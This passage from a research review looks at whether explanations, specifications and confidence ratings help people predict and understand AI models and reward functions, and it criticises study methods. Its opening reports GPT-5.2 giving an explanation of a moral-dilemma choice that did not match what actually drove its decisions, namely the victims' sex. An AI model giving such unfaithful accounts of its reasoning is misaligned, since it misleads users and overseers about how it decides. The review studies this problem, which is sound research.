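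For 5% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, all five readers were wrong after seeing the explanation. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A person who believed the explanation would have learned a rule about action and inaction, but the model's choices depended on who would die. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this one, with an average normalised gain of 6%, compared with 43% for judgements about diabetes.

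*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for three smaller open models that answered questions about a passage of text. GPT-5 mini read the explanations and had to predict the model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. Its accuracy rose by 18 to 24 percentage points when it saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, and by 10 to 17 points when it saw the sentence that had influenced the model most. Justifications written after the answer added 3 to 4 points, and the most influential individual words added almost nothing.

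The large gain from step-by-step reasoning should be interpreted with some caution. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model had already written in its reasoning that the passage doesn't mention such an office. GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer, but it could have taken this straight from the reasoning.

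Better predictions may also reflect knowledge of the task more than knowledge of the model. When Hong and Roth gave the reader reasoning from Llama 3, its accuracy rose by 24 points in predicting Llama 3's answers and by an average of 18 points in predicting the other two models' answers. Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models that had given the same answer, and found that the normalised gain was only 2 to 4 percentage points higher with a model's own explanation than with another model's. This advantage was consistent across five families of models, so the explanations contain something specific to the model that wrote them, but another model could have supplied most of the information that helped the reader.

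This suggests a control for studies with people. One group would read the model's own explanation, and another would read a different model's explanation of the same answer. Only the difference between the groups would be evidence that people had learned about the model in particular.

### What happens when people do the predicting

Results with human readers are much less impressive. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them, a normalised gain of about 5% by Mayne's formula. The difference is roughly 15 answers in 700, small enough to be due to chance.

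People in the newer study did far worse than the 81% to 84% that Chen's annotators achieved with explanations from GPT-4. This is probably partly because they had to predict an answer every time, while Chen's measure left out the roughly 40% of questions that the explanation didn't settle.

The results also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when they added a relevant fact to the question, but fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 wrote the new question.

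Participants' written reasons help explain this. People did well when an explanation contained a rule they could apply to the new question. They were unsure when the question changed a condition the explanation didn't cover. Some people also changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded from this that the model would consider police officers to be in danger.

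### Stand-ins for people

Human participants are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a program in their place. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) used a small neural network to test explanations of a learned reward function. An algorithm had learned the function from 1,000 expert trajectories in a grid world where a player rescues people from a burning building. Each explanation showed two short trajectories that began in the same situation, and the average reward for each. For instance, one might show that walking towards the fire extinguisher earns more than walking away from it.

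The researchers trained the network on 800 of these pairs, described by 46 features they had chosen, and then used it to predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the true rewards, so they accounted for no more than 36% of the variation. The network learned more from pairs selected by a search program than from random pairs. It learned most when the researchers prioritised pairs with a large difference in reward, while prioritising short trajectories made little difference or did harm.

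Wehner and colleagues point out that short, simple pairs may suit people better than they suit a network, because a network can keep track of many features at once while people can only draw conclusions about a few. People also would not go through 800 pairs. But they would already think that rescuing people from a fire is probably good, which the network had to learn from scratch. The researchers recommend a user study but did not run one, so the network's scores are evidence of how much information the explanations contain, and only weak evidence of what people would learn from them.

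A language model is a more natural substitute because it can read the same explanation as a person and has much of the same general knowledge. Two of the studies above measured agreement between its judgements and people's with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Between people | Between people and the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring yes-or-no answers (Chen and colleagues) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
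| Inferring which reply a model prefers (Chen and colleagues) | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Checking news summaries (Limpijankit and colleagues) | 0.35 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.71 |
| Checking medical advice (Limpijankit and colleagues) | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.74 |

On most of these tasks, the language model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. This is less reassuring for the choices between replies, the task most like a reward model's, because people agreed so little with one another there. GPT-3.5 agreed with people much less than GPT-4 did. Its kappa was 0.34 for the yes-or-no answers and 0.06 for the choices between replies.

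In these tasks, annotators followed fairly strict rules to judge whether an answer follows from an explanation or whether an item appears in a text. In the January 2026 study, where people could predict however they liked, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.2 if yes and no are equally common.

Explanations also improved the model readers' accuracy far more than people's. On the full set of questions, which covered explanations from three models, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker reader and 15 points for a stronger one. People's accuracy rose by 2 points on their smaller set. Part of this gap may come from the procedure. The language models first decided whether they could infer an answer, whereas people always had to guess, so an explanation could raise a model's score just by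 leading it to answer. Still, a researcher who tested only language models would have concluded that the explanations were very useful.

Agreement between programs can't replace a comparison with people. Hong and Roth repeated part of their experiment with a second language model, DeepSeek-R1, and again found that step-by-step reasoning helped most. They then trained small student models on each kind of explanation and measured how well the students imitated the original model. Results from the two methods agreed most for step-by-step reasoning. For explanations that quoted influential sentences or words, the agreement was weak or the rankings were opposite. Hong and Roth leave open how closely these results match what people do.

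Language models that stand in for people are most useful for discarding explanations before a user study begins. If reading an explanation doesn't improve the predictions of a model with plenty of time and a good memory, it probably won't improve people's predictions either. If the model's predictions do improve, the study is worth running with people, using enough of the same questions to compare their answers with the model's one by one.

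### Published specifications as explanations

Some developers publish a specification of how their models should behave. This is the closest thing the public has to a written reward function, although it describes what the developer wants, not what training has produced. A specification can include examples as well as rules. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces a rule against lying, with an example in which a user has cheated on their girlfriend and asks whether she will forgive them. In the bad reply, the model assures the user that she will if they are truly sorry, and in the good one it admits that it can't predict this.

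*SpecEval* tests whether models follow the rules in their developers' specifications. No published study appears to test whether people who have read a developer's specification can predict what its model will do.

The nearest evidence concerns instructions people write themselves. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked people to write the instructions for an emotional support chatbot and to judge how strongly it would show traits such as empathy, formality and sycophancy. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits analysed. If people can't anticipate the effect of a short text they wrote themselves, reading a long one by somebody else may not help them much.

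However, the study compared people's expectations with a score based on a language model's internal activity, not with the chatbot's behaviour. For each trait, the researchers prompted a small language model to show the trait and then its opposite, and took the difference between its average internal activity in the two cases. They scored each set of instructions by how far the activity it produced pointed in the direction of that difference. When a person expected more empathy than the score indicated, either the person or the score may have been wrong. Having other people rate the chatbots' actual replies would help to settle which.

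A study of published specifications could ask two groups, only one of which has read the specification, to predict how the model responds to new requests, and score their predictions against the model's actual replies. The questions would have to include cases that common sense doesn't settle, such as a conflict between two rules or a surprising choice by the developer. The researchers would also need to record whether each reply followed the specification, so that they don't blame readers for wrong predictions when the model breaks a rule.

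## Whether the measures capture understanding

Someone who has read a model's specification might predict its replies well and still be unable to state its rules. People can disagree about which of these abilities counts as understanding, but data can help show whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct validity. Scores from tests of the same ability should agree with each other, rise when people get better information, and differ from scores for other things, such as planning skill or mental effort.

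### Four tests and two components

The main check on tests of reward understanding is an experiment in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming* (Sanneman and Shah, 2023). The researchers used factor analysis to compare four measures, including feature ranking and best demonstration. These measures are indirect because nobody can directly observe a person's idea of a reward function. The experiment also appears in Sanneman's thesis.

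Factor analysis is a way to look for a smaller number of hidden quantities, or components, that could produce the correlations between a set of tests. A test's loading on a component is its correlation with that component. In the simplest case, the correlation between two tests of the same component is the product of their loadings.

Suppose two feature tests have loadings of 0.8 and two policy tests have loadings of 0.6. If a single component lay behind all four, each feature test would correlate with each policy test at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. If there were two components with a correlation of 0.5 between them, that figure would halve. The correlations in this invented example would then be:

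| | Feature test 2 | Policy test 1 | Policy test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature test 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Feature test 2 | | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Policy test 1 | | | 0.36 |

The real analysis found two components. One reflects how closely a person's features and weights match the agent's, and the other reflects how closely the resulting policies match. The policy tests had weaker loadings. Sanneman and colleagues think this is probably because people must also turn a reward function into a policy. A squared loading is the share of the variation in scores that the component accounts for. In the invented example, this is 64% for the feature tests and 36% for the policy tests, so luck and other abilities would affect the policy scores more.

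This result counts against the single score that Sanneman and Shah had proposed in 2021:

C = F + P

where F is the feature score, P the policy score and C the total. Put both parts on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose one owner of the delivery robot scores 0.9 on features and 0.4 on policy, while another scores 0.4 and 0.9. Both total 1.3, although one has trouble planning routes and the other doesn't know the weights. An explanation that raised feature scores and lowered policy scores by the same amount would seem to have no effect. A sum could still be useful to a designer who cares equally about both, but it makes sense to report the two parts as well.

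Factor analysis doesn't show why scores go together, and the researchers have to name the components themselves. The feature tests ask about lists of features and the policy tests ask about trajectories, so some of the agreement within each pair may come from the format. Someone who is good at reading grids would tend to do well on both policy tests whatever they knew about the reward. Researchers could check this by swapping the formats, asking about policy in words ("Would the robot cross two patches of mud to save four steps?") and about features with pairs of routes that differ in only one feature. If the scores still grouped by content, the two components would be more convincing as measures of two kinds of understanding.

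### Predicting without knowing the rule

A more recent experiment also found that people's success at prediction can differ from their success at description. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people a task with an exactly known rule but no reward function. Participants saw a wavy curve and predicted whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. Every class A curve contained an added peak and every class B curve an added valley, hidden among random bumps of similar size. A heat map highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly determined the class. No real AI was involved, so the researchers could be certain of the rule.

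Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted 20 more without it, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used. For 51 of them, the heat map always highlighted the right place. Their results were:

| Predictions | Described the rule correctly | Described something else or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| At least 16 of 20 correct | 12 | 11 |
| Fewer than 16 correct | 2 | 26 |

The two measures have a correlation of about 0.5. Nearly everyone who could describe the rule could also use it to make predictions. But almost half of the good predictors described the wrong pattern or none, so a researcher who relied on predictions alone would have credited them with knowledge they may not have had.

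Participants may also have known more than they could say, since the shape of an abstract curve is hard to describe. Baer and colleagues suggest interviewing people or having them think aloud while they predict. Another option is to have them draw a curve that the AI would put in class A, which tests whether they know the rule without asking them to describe it.

### More features and more work

If a test measures understanding, people should score lower when the reward function is harder to understand. In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, people did score lower, and had a higher workload, when the reward function had more features. Workload is how the mental resources a task demands compare with those a person has available. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, six questions that people answer after a task, but they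 can also use performance on a second task done at the same time or physical signs such as heart rate.

Stating the reward information directly worked well for both simple and complex reward functions, but giving people all or nearly all of it was associated with higher workload. Abstractions, which group features into broader concepts, supported understanding better than any other approach except direct statement. In complex settings, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings.

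Sanneman's thesis extends these comparisons to people doing several tasks at once and to teams with different numbers of agents. It finds the same trade-off between complete information and workload, and stresses that abstractions must suit the domain and the user. People rated scenarios with more agents more favourably, possibly because each agent then had a simpler plan.

Stating the weights directly may be enough for people to answer questions about them, but not enough for people to judge which of two reward functions would produce a better agent. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, practitioners making this judgement often picked the worse function when they saw only the functions. They also took about twice as long on average as they did with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, although this difference was not statistically significant.

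### Controlling how wrong an explanation is

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah took the comparison further by varying the quality of abstractions in measured steps. They generated heat maps with the information bottleneck method, which looks for a summary that is simple but still predicts what matters. For a grid of squares with different rewards, it chooses regions that

maximise I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

where X is the square, Y its reward, and Z the region that contains it. I measures information in bits. I(X; Z) is the map's complexity, or how much the region tells you about which square you are on. A map with one region has a complexity of 0 bits, and one with eight equal regions has 3. I(Y; Z) is how much the region tells you about the reward. A larger β puts more emphasis on simplicity, so the map has fewer regions.

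If a region of the map contains two squares worth 0.5 and 1, its best single value is 0.75. That value is wrong by 0.25 for each square, so the distortion, which measures the map's error, is 0.25², or about 0.06. If the squares are worth −1 and +1, the best value is 0 and the distortion is 1.

Adding regions normally both raises complexity and lowers distortion. To separate the two effects, the researchers also made maps that grouped squares by row or column instead of by reward. These could be just as complex as the reward-based maps but were much less accurate. Three ways of grouping and five levels of complexity gave 15 possible maps, each with between one and eight regions.

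The second experiment used 122 colours instead of squares, and each colour's reward depended on how much blue it contained. In one version, the reward rose smoothly with the amount of blue. In the other, the researchers divided the blue scale into eight bands with unrelated rewards, so two almost identical colours could be worth 0.5 and −0.5. Each participant answered one set of questions about a smooth reward function and another about an abrupt one. The analysis included 45 of the 47 people who completed the experiment.

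| Task | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 (p < 0.001) |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, abrupt rewards | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

All the ranking correlations were significant (p < 0.001). The workload correlations were mostly weak, but workload rose significantly with complexity in each experiment when the researchers combined both reward functions and allowed for differences between people.

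The best-demonstration test failed in the colour task partly because some people with uninformative maps guessed the best route. Routes had to be nine squares long, and a five-by-five grid has only 70 routes of that length between opposite corners. People probably favour some of these routes when they guess. If many people follow the edge of the grid when they have no information, an uninformative map will look useful whenever the best route runs along the edge.

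The ranking correlations are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, because people could see the heat map while they answered. On the random grid, someone who faithfully copies a one-region map gives all 25 squares the same rank. No pair is in the right order, so the score is 0. The same person would score much higher with an eight-region map without understanding the agent any better.

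People can score poorly even when the correlation is strong. A straight line fitted to the results from both grids gives an average ranking score of only 0.35 for a map with no distortion, barely above the chance level for a long list. The line may fit poorly for maps with little distortion, but it suggests that people lost many points for reasons other than distortion in the map. The word "importance" may have been partly to blame. In the researchers' sample answer, squares worth +1 and −1 share first place, but some people might rank the squares from best to worst.

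The experiment also leaves open how well the tests separate understanding from workload. Sanneman and colleagues compared understanding with distortion and workload with complexity, but it also matters how understanding varies with complexity and workload with distortion. If ranking scores fell as complexity rose while distortion stayed the same, the scores would partly reflect the effort of reading the map. The design allows this analysis because the maps vary in complexity and distortion separately.

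### When the answer is already in the explanation

Copying from a heat map is an example of answer leakage, where the explanation contains the answer to the test question. Leakage can make the most explicit explanation look best even if people forget it as soon as it disappears. The simplest precaution is to remove the explanation before the test and ask about a new case.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) used this design for an AI that scored credit applicants. After exploring explanations of the AI's scores, people answered questions about two new applicants without being able to look up the answers in the system. The questions included whether increasing one feature would raise or lower the applicant's score, which single change would bring the score to 50, and whether a given feature was the most important one for all applicants. Questions about a new applicant are harder to answer by repeating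 a remembered sentence.

Removing the explanation makes memory part of the test. This is appropriate for a pedestrian who has to react to a delivery robot, but less so for an engineer who can keep the robot's weights on a screen. A study could test everyone on new maps and keep the explanation visible for only half the participants. The difference between the groups would show how much people depend on seeing it.

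As another precaution, Baer and colleagues used a heat map that stayed visible but showed only where to look. Participants still had to notice whether the highlighted part was a peak or a valley and know which class that meant. A test of reward understanding could likewise state the weights in the explanation and ask questions about routes. This would prevent copying but bring back the problem of planning skill.

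### Short tests and lucky answers

Participants in the information bottleneck experiments answered each kind of question only twice. Two answers can be enough to compare groups, but they are weak evidence of what an individual understands, because that person may have misread one map or guessed one route.

Reliability is the extent to which a test would give the same person a similar score again. One sign of it is internal consistency, which is higher when people who do well on some questions also do well on the others. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026) measured what people had learned about a game from explanations. Internal consistency was 0.65 for questions about the game's rules and strategy, and 0.49 for questions about applying them in practical scenarios. Researchers often aim for at least 0.7 or 0.8.

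A standard formula estimates how much a longer test would help:

new consistency = kα ÷ (1 + (k − 1)α)

where α is the current consistency and k is how many times longer the test becomes. To reach 0.8, the knowledge test would need just over twice as many questions of the same kind, and the practical test just over four times as many.

Unreliable tests also make it harder to establish construct validity. The highest correlation one would expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the two tests of the game, this is √(0.65 × 0.49), or about 0.56, even if both measure the same thing. A researcher who found a correlation of 0.5 might wrongly conclude that knowing about the game and being able to play it are quite separate. Low reliability could also explain the weaker loadings of Sanneman and Shah's policy tests, so the tests' reliability should appear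 alongside the loadings.

More questions also make it easier to recognise guessing. Someone who guesses on Baer's test has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. On a test with two such questions, they would have a 25% chance of a perfect score.

Even a long test needs a correction for its chance level, because a score of 0.5 can mean a good deal of knowledge on one test and none on another. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026), a study of how well people understand a tool for assessing fairness, warns that multiple-choice questions can overstate understanding, and combines questions about facts, predictions and explanations in people's own words. To compare tests with different chance levels, a researcher can use

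corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (highest attainable score − chance)

In Baer's study, people with fully correct heat maps got 69% of their predictions right, which is a corrected score of 0.38 if chance is 50% and the maximum is 100%. People whose heat maps covered only 70% of the right region got 54.4% right, a corrected score of 0.09. The true corrected scores may be slightly higher, because the random bumps could hide a peak or valley and make even someone who knew the rule predict wrongly.

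A program can find the highest attainable score by answering as well as possible from the explanation people see. For Sanneman's heat maps, it would rank the squares using only the values of their regions. If the program scored 0.6 and a person scored 0.5, most of the person's missing points would be due to the map. If the program scored 0.95 instead, the person would have missed much of the information in the map. The chance score can be estimated from people who answer without a map, which accounts for habits such as following the edge of the grid.

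### Separating understanding from planning and effort

In the colour task, the best-demonstration score falls if a person mismatches colours between the heat map and the route grid or makes a mistake in comparing routes. Running a person's stated weights through a planning program can help identify planning mistakes, but only if the person can put their beliefs into numbers.

A separate planning test avoids this requirement. Before learning about the robot, people would get the complete reward function for an unrelated agent and draw its best routes. The grids would have the rewards written on the squares, so people would not have to infer or remember them. Researchers could then compare people with similar planning scores. They could also use the same format for the explanation and the test, as in Sanneman's grid task, so that people would not have to match colours.

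A questionnaire at the end is not enough to measure workload, since someone may report little effort because an explanation was clear or because they stopped trying. It is better to have people answer some questions with nothing else to do and others while they do a second task, such as monitoring another robot. If they answer well only when they have nothing else to do, they can understand the explanation but may be unable to use that understanding at work. Researchers should vary the order of the conditions, since people may improve with practice or get tired.

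Aviation researchers use a technique that fits this design, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, in which people answer questions about critical information at several points during a task. Sanneman and colleagues suggest a similar approach for explanations of AI, but point out that it isn't obvious how to ask about something as abstract as a reward function mid-task. Questions about the next choice between two routes might be short enough to ask at that point.

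### Agents that don't do what their reward function implies

A person can also lose points because the agent is bad at its job. Suppose the delivery robot would earn a large reward for recharging but never learned to enter the charging station. Someone who has watched it will probably say that it doesn't value recharging, which fits its behaviour but not its reward function.

A test of reward understanding is cleanest when researchers compute the best behaviour with a planning program instead of training an agent. If the task is too large for that, they can check that the trained agent nearly always takes actions that score well under its own reward function, and leave out situations where it doesn't. They can also train several agents for each goal. Towers and colleagues used only one for each goal in the Ms. Pacman survey, so their results can't separate how recognisable a goal was from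 the habits of the agent that pursued it.

Sometimes people need to understand an agent's flaw. Baer and colleagues propose separately varying whether an AI is right about its task and whether the explanation describes the AI accurately. An explanation can accurately describe a model that has learned a spurious pattern. For the robot, researchers would compare a version that can recharge with one that can't, and give some people an account of its reward function and others an account of its behaviour. Each person would then answer what the robot earns points for and what it will do. The two questions would have separate answer keys, so someone who knows that recharging is rewarded but that the robot won't do it would get full marks.

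### Larger tasks and later tests

Both tasks were small and artificial, so it is hard to know how well the tests would work for a warehouse robot with dozens of features. Even moving from squares to colours weakened the strongest ranking correlation from −0.97 to −0.47. The method for generating the heat maps would also have to change, because the exact version slows down considerably as the number of squares grows.

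An important advantage of small tasks is that researchers know the right answer and can stop people from relying on what they already know. Baer and colleagues chose abstract curves for this reason. In a realistic task, researchers could partly prevent this reliance by giving half the agents a preference that goes against common sense. If a robot prefers gravel to smooth pavement, people who predict its behaviour correctly on new maps have probably learned something about that robot.

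A test of whether understanding transfers to situations unlike the ones people learned from has to change more than the layout. For example, people could learn about a delivery robot on small grids, then predict what a robot with the same reward function would do in a building with corridors and lifts. If they did well only on the grids, they may have just learned how to solve that kind of puzzle. A poor result in the building could also mean that the task was too difficult, so researchers would first need to confirm that people who know the reward function's weights can solve it.

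These short studies also don't test whether understanding lasts. Participants in the information bottleneck study answered questions straight after each scenario, and the whole grid survey took 19.5 minutes on average. Half of the participants in Baer's study finished within about 12 minutes. The owner of a delivery robot may read an explanation once and need it weeks later, when the robot unexpectedly drives through mud.

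A follow-up test a week later, with new maps and no explanation, would measure what people retain. Some participants should skip the first test, because answering questions is practice and could improve their memory. A third group could take a second, equally difficult set of questions within an hour of the first. If their individual scores changed a lot, similar changes after a week would reflect the test's unreliability more than forgetting.

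## Whether confidence and self-rated understanding track comprehension

A second session with new maps takes time and money, but asking people how well they understand an agent takes less than a minute. Some researchers ask people to rate an explanation, or their own understanding, as a whole. Others ask how sure people are of each answer on a test. Either kind of rating can replace a test only if people who give high ratings also do well on the test.

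### What the questionnaires ask

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) wrote a questionnaire called the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system. *Features of Explainability* (2022) reproduces the scale's eight statements, worded for an app. People rate how far they agree that they understand how the app works from the explanation, that the explanation has enough detail and seems complete, and that it lets them judge when to trust the app. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used the scale with five possible answers per statement.

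Hoffman and colleagues checked the scale by asking 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers which statements were essential, and dropped one that many found confusing. The scale's internal consistency was high, at 0.86. Eight volunteers then rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control, including good ones written by experts and bad ones the researchers had written with errors and irrelevant details. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, a large difference that fell just short of significance with only eight raters (p < 0.08).

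These checks support the scale as a measure of satisfaction, but they didn't test what the volunteers had learned. Hoffman and colleagues hypothesise that satisfying explanations help people understand the system well, and that this understanding helps them use it well.

The word "understand" is also ambiguous. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. The delivery robot's owner could truthfully agree that they understand how it works because they know how to send a parcel, even if they have never noticed that it avoids mud.

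Satisfaction questions also lack a baseline, because people who saw no explanation have none to rate. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), these participants skipped the statements about the agent and its explanations and rated only how well the practice section had prepared them for the test.

### Scoring confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are correct. The simplest measure of a mismatch is

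overconfidence = average confidence − share of correct answers

A negative result means that the person is underconfident. The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who is certain and always right scores 0, and someone who is certain and always wrong scores 1.

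Suppose a person predicts the delivery robot's route on ten maps, says they are 80% sure each time, and gets four right. Their overconfidence is 80 − 40 = 40 percentage points. Each correct answer contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each wrong one 0.8² = 0.64, so the Brier score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.40. If they had said 40% each time, the same answers would have scored (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) ÷ 10 = 0.24.

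| Confidence in the four correct answers | Confidence in the six wrong answers | Overconfidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 points | 0.40 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 points | 0.24 |
| 80% | 30% | 10 points | 0.07 |

The person in the second row is not overconfident, but their ratings don't help identify the four correct predictions. The person in the third row is slightly overconfident, but their ratings are far more useful to an engineer, who can rely on the confident predictions and check the others. Researchers measure the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.5 in the first two rows and 1 in the third.

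The Brier score also gives people a reason to report their confidence honestly. Lower scores are better, and someone with a 60% chance of being right expects a score of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.40 if they say 100%. Huang and colleagues instead add or subtract the confidence rating, so a person who knows how the scoring works should choose the highest rating whenever they are more likely to be right than wrong.

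Overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are as well as on the person. In the 2021 study by Lee and colleagues, people drew the best route on 89% of the easiest maps and 36% of the hardest. Someone with the same scores who always reported 70% confidence would have been 19 points underconfident on the easiest maps and 34 points overconfident on the hardest. A claim that people are overconfident about an agent therefore needs to include how difficult the test was.

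Ten answers are also too few to say much about one person. Someone whose long-run accuracy is 60% will get four or fewer out of ten right about 17% of the time, so an apparent overconfidence of 40 points could really be 20. The same problem affects comparisons between high and low scorers. Low scorers typically overestimate themselves, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect, but *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out that this is partly regression to the mean. Some low scorers were merely unlucky, which makes their confidence look too high.

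### When people have to explain

People often think they can explain how something works until they try. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

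People rated their understanding higher before writing an explanation than afterwards. They overestimated it more for mechanisms than for facts, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This may be because people know when they have failed to name a capital city, but have no such clear sign that an explanation is incomplete. They may also mistake being able to name a thing's parts for knowing how the parts work together. The delivery robot's owner could make this mistake after reading the list "mud, recharging, steps".

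In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people who had read explanations of an AI that estimated a borrower's risk of missing a loan payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, with values that raised the estimated risk in red and values that lowered it in blue. They could load other requests or invent one and see what the AI predicted. Then they described how the AI worked in 50 to 100 words, predicted its estimates for new requests, and saw their results. Forty people did this over video with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online.

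At every stage, participants rated their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7 that, unlike most, had defined levels. Level 1 meant knowing what information the AI used and what it predicted, level 4 meant also knowing the relative importance of the features, and level 7 meant knowing how much each value counted and how the features interacted.

| Point at which people rated themselves | With a moderator | Online |
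|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | not included | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online participants rated themselves above level 4 before they saw any explanation. The explanations raised their ratings significantly, but their later performance didn't justify them. They got an average of 2.66 of the eight test questions right, and the people with a moderator got 2.85, compared with about 1.87 for guessing. After correction for chance, these scores are 0.13 and 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The online group was more confident about its answers, even though it scored slightly lower.

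The moderated group's ratings fell after writing, with 48% of participants lowering theirs, which fits the original illusion well. Only 25% of online participants lowered theirs, and the change was not significant. Online participants spent less than seven minutes on their descriptions, compared with nearly eleven in the moderated group, and a hurried description may not expose many gaps in understanding.

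The large drop in ratings at the end of the online study is weaker evidence of an illusion that people can discover by themselves, because participants had just seen their marks. The marks may even have been too discouraging. Online participants who got five of the eight questions right, far above chance, still lowered their ratings on average. There was also no group that rated their understanding repeatedly without writing a description or taking a test, which would have shown how much ratings drift when people simply answer the same question again.

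### Checking a robot's rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL* (short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic"), tested confidence on a task closer to checking a reward function. STL is also the abbreviation for signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what a robot must do and when. A rule might require a robot to stay away from an opponent at all times and reach a flag within a set number of seconds. Researchers often describe such rules as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than its own authors.

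In one experiment, 62 people checked rules for a blue team in a game of capture the flag played on a grid. Each person saw 30 combinations of a starting position and a set of rules. For each combination, they decided whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules. The rules appeared as formulas, as indented English text, or as decision trees. Participants earned extra money for each correct answer.

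Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But the correct answer in half of the 60 cases was that every plan won, so someone who always gave that answer would have averaged about 50%. Participants leaned towards it, and were usually right when every plan won and usually wrong when the rules allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that many stopped after finding one winning plan. An owner who checks the delivery robot's reward function by picturing one good delivery could miss a fault in the same way.

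After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale from very unconfident to very confident. They were more confident when they were right (p = 0.005), but the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so confidence was almost useless for identifying mistakes. The 13 people who knew formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Familiarity with these methods was associated with somewhat higher scores (ρ = 0.28). Experts may therefore know more without being better at recognising their own errors, although a group of 13 is too small to rule out a moderate difference.

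Siu and colleagues call their participants overconfident, which is reasonable for people who are very confident and usually wrong. But the size of the overconfidence is unknown because nobody defined how often a "confident" answer should be right. The Ms. Pacman survey by Towers and colleagues has the same limitation. The weak relationship between confidence and correctness is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on what the labels mean.

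Participants also preferred the English text to the formulas and decision trees, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. A researcher who chose a format based on these preferences would have no evidence that it reduced mistakes.

### Ratings compared with predictions

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) compared people's ratings of explanations with how well they could predict a model's output. Thirty-two students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted whether one model would call a film review positive or negative, and whether another would place a person's income above $50,000. They did this first without explanations and then with them. The researchers chose cases so that the models were wrong half the time, which kept people from succeeding by giving the true answer.

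Participants also rated explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The table compares these ratings with the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Rating, reviews | Change, reviews | Rating, income | Change, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the main features | 4.78 | +1.0 | 5.36 | +11.3 |
| A rule that usually fixes the prediction | 3.86 | +1.7 | 4.99 | +5.0 |
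| A similar known example | 4.45 | +3.7 | 4.20 | +1.7 |
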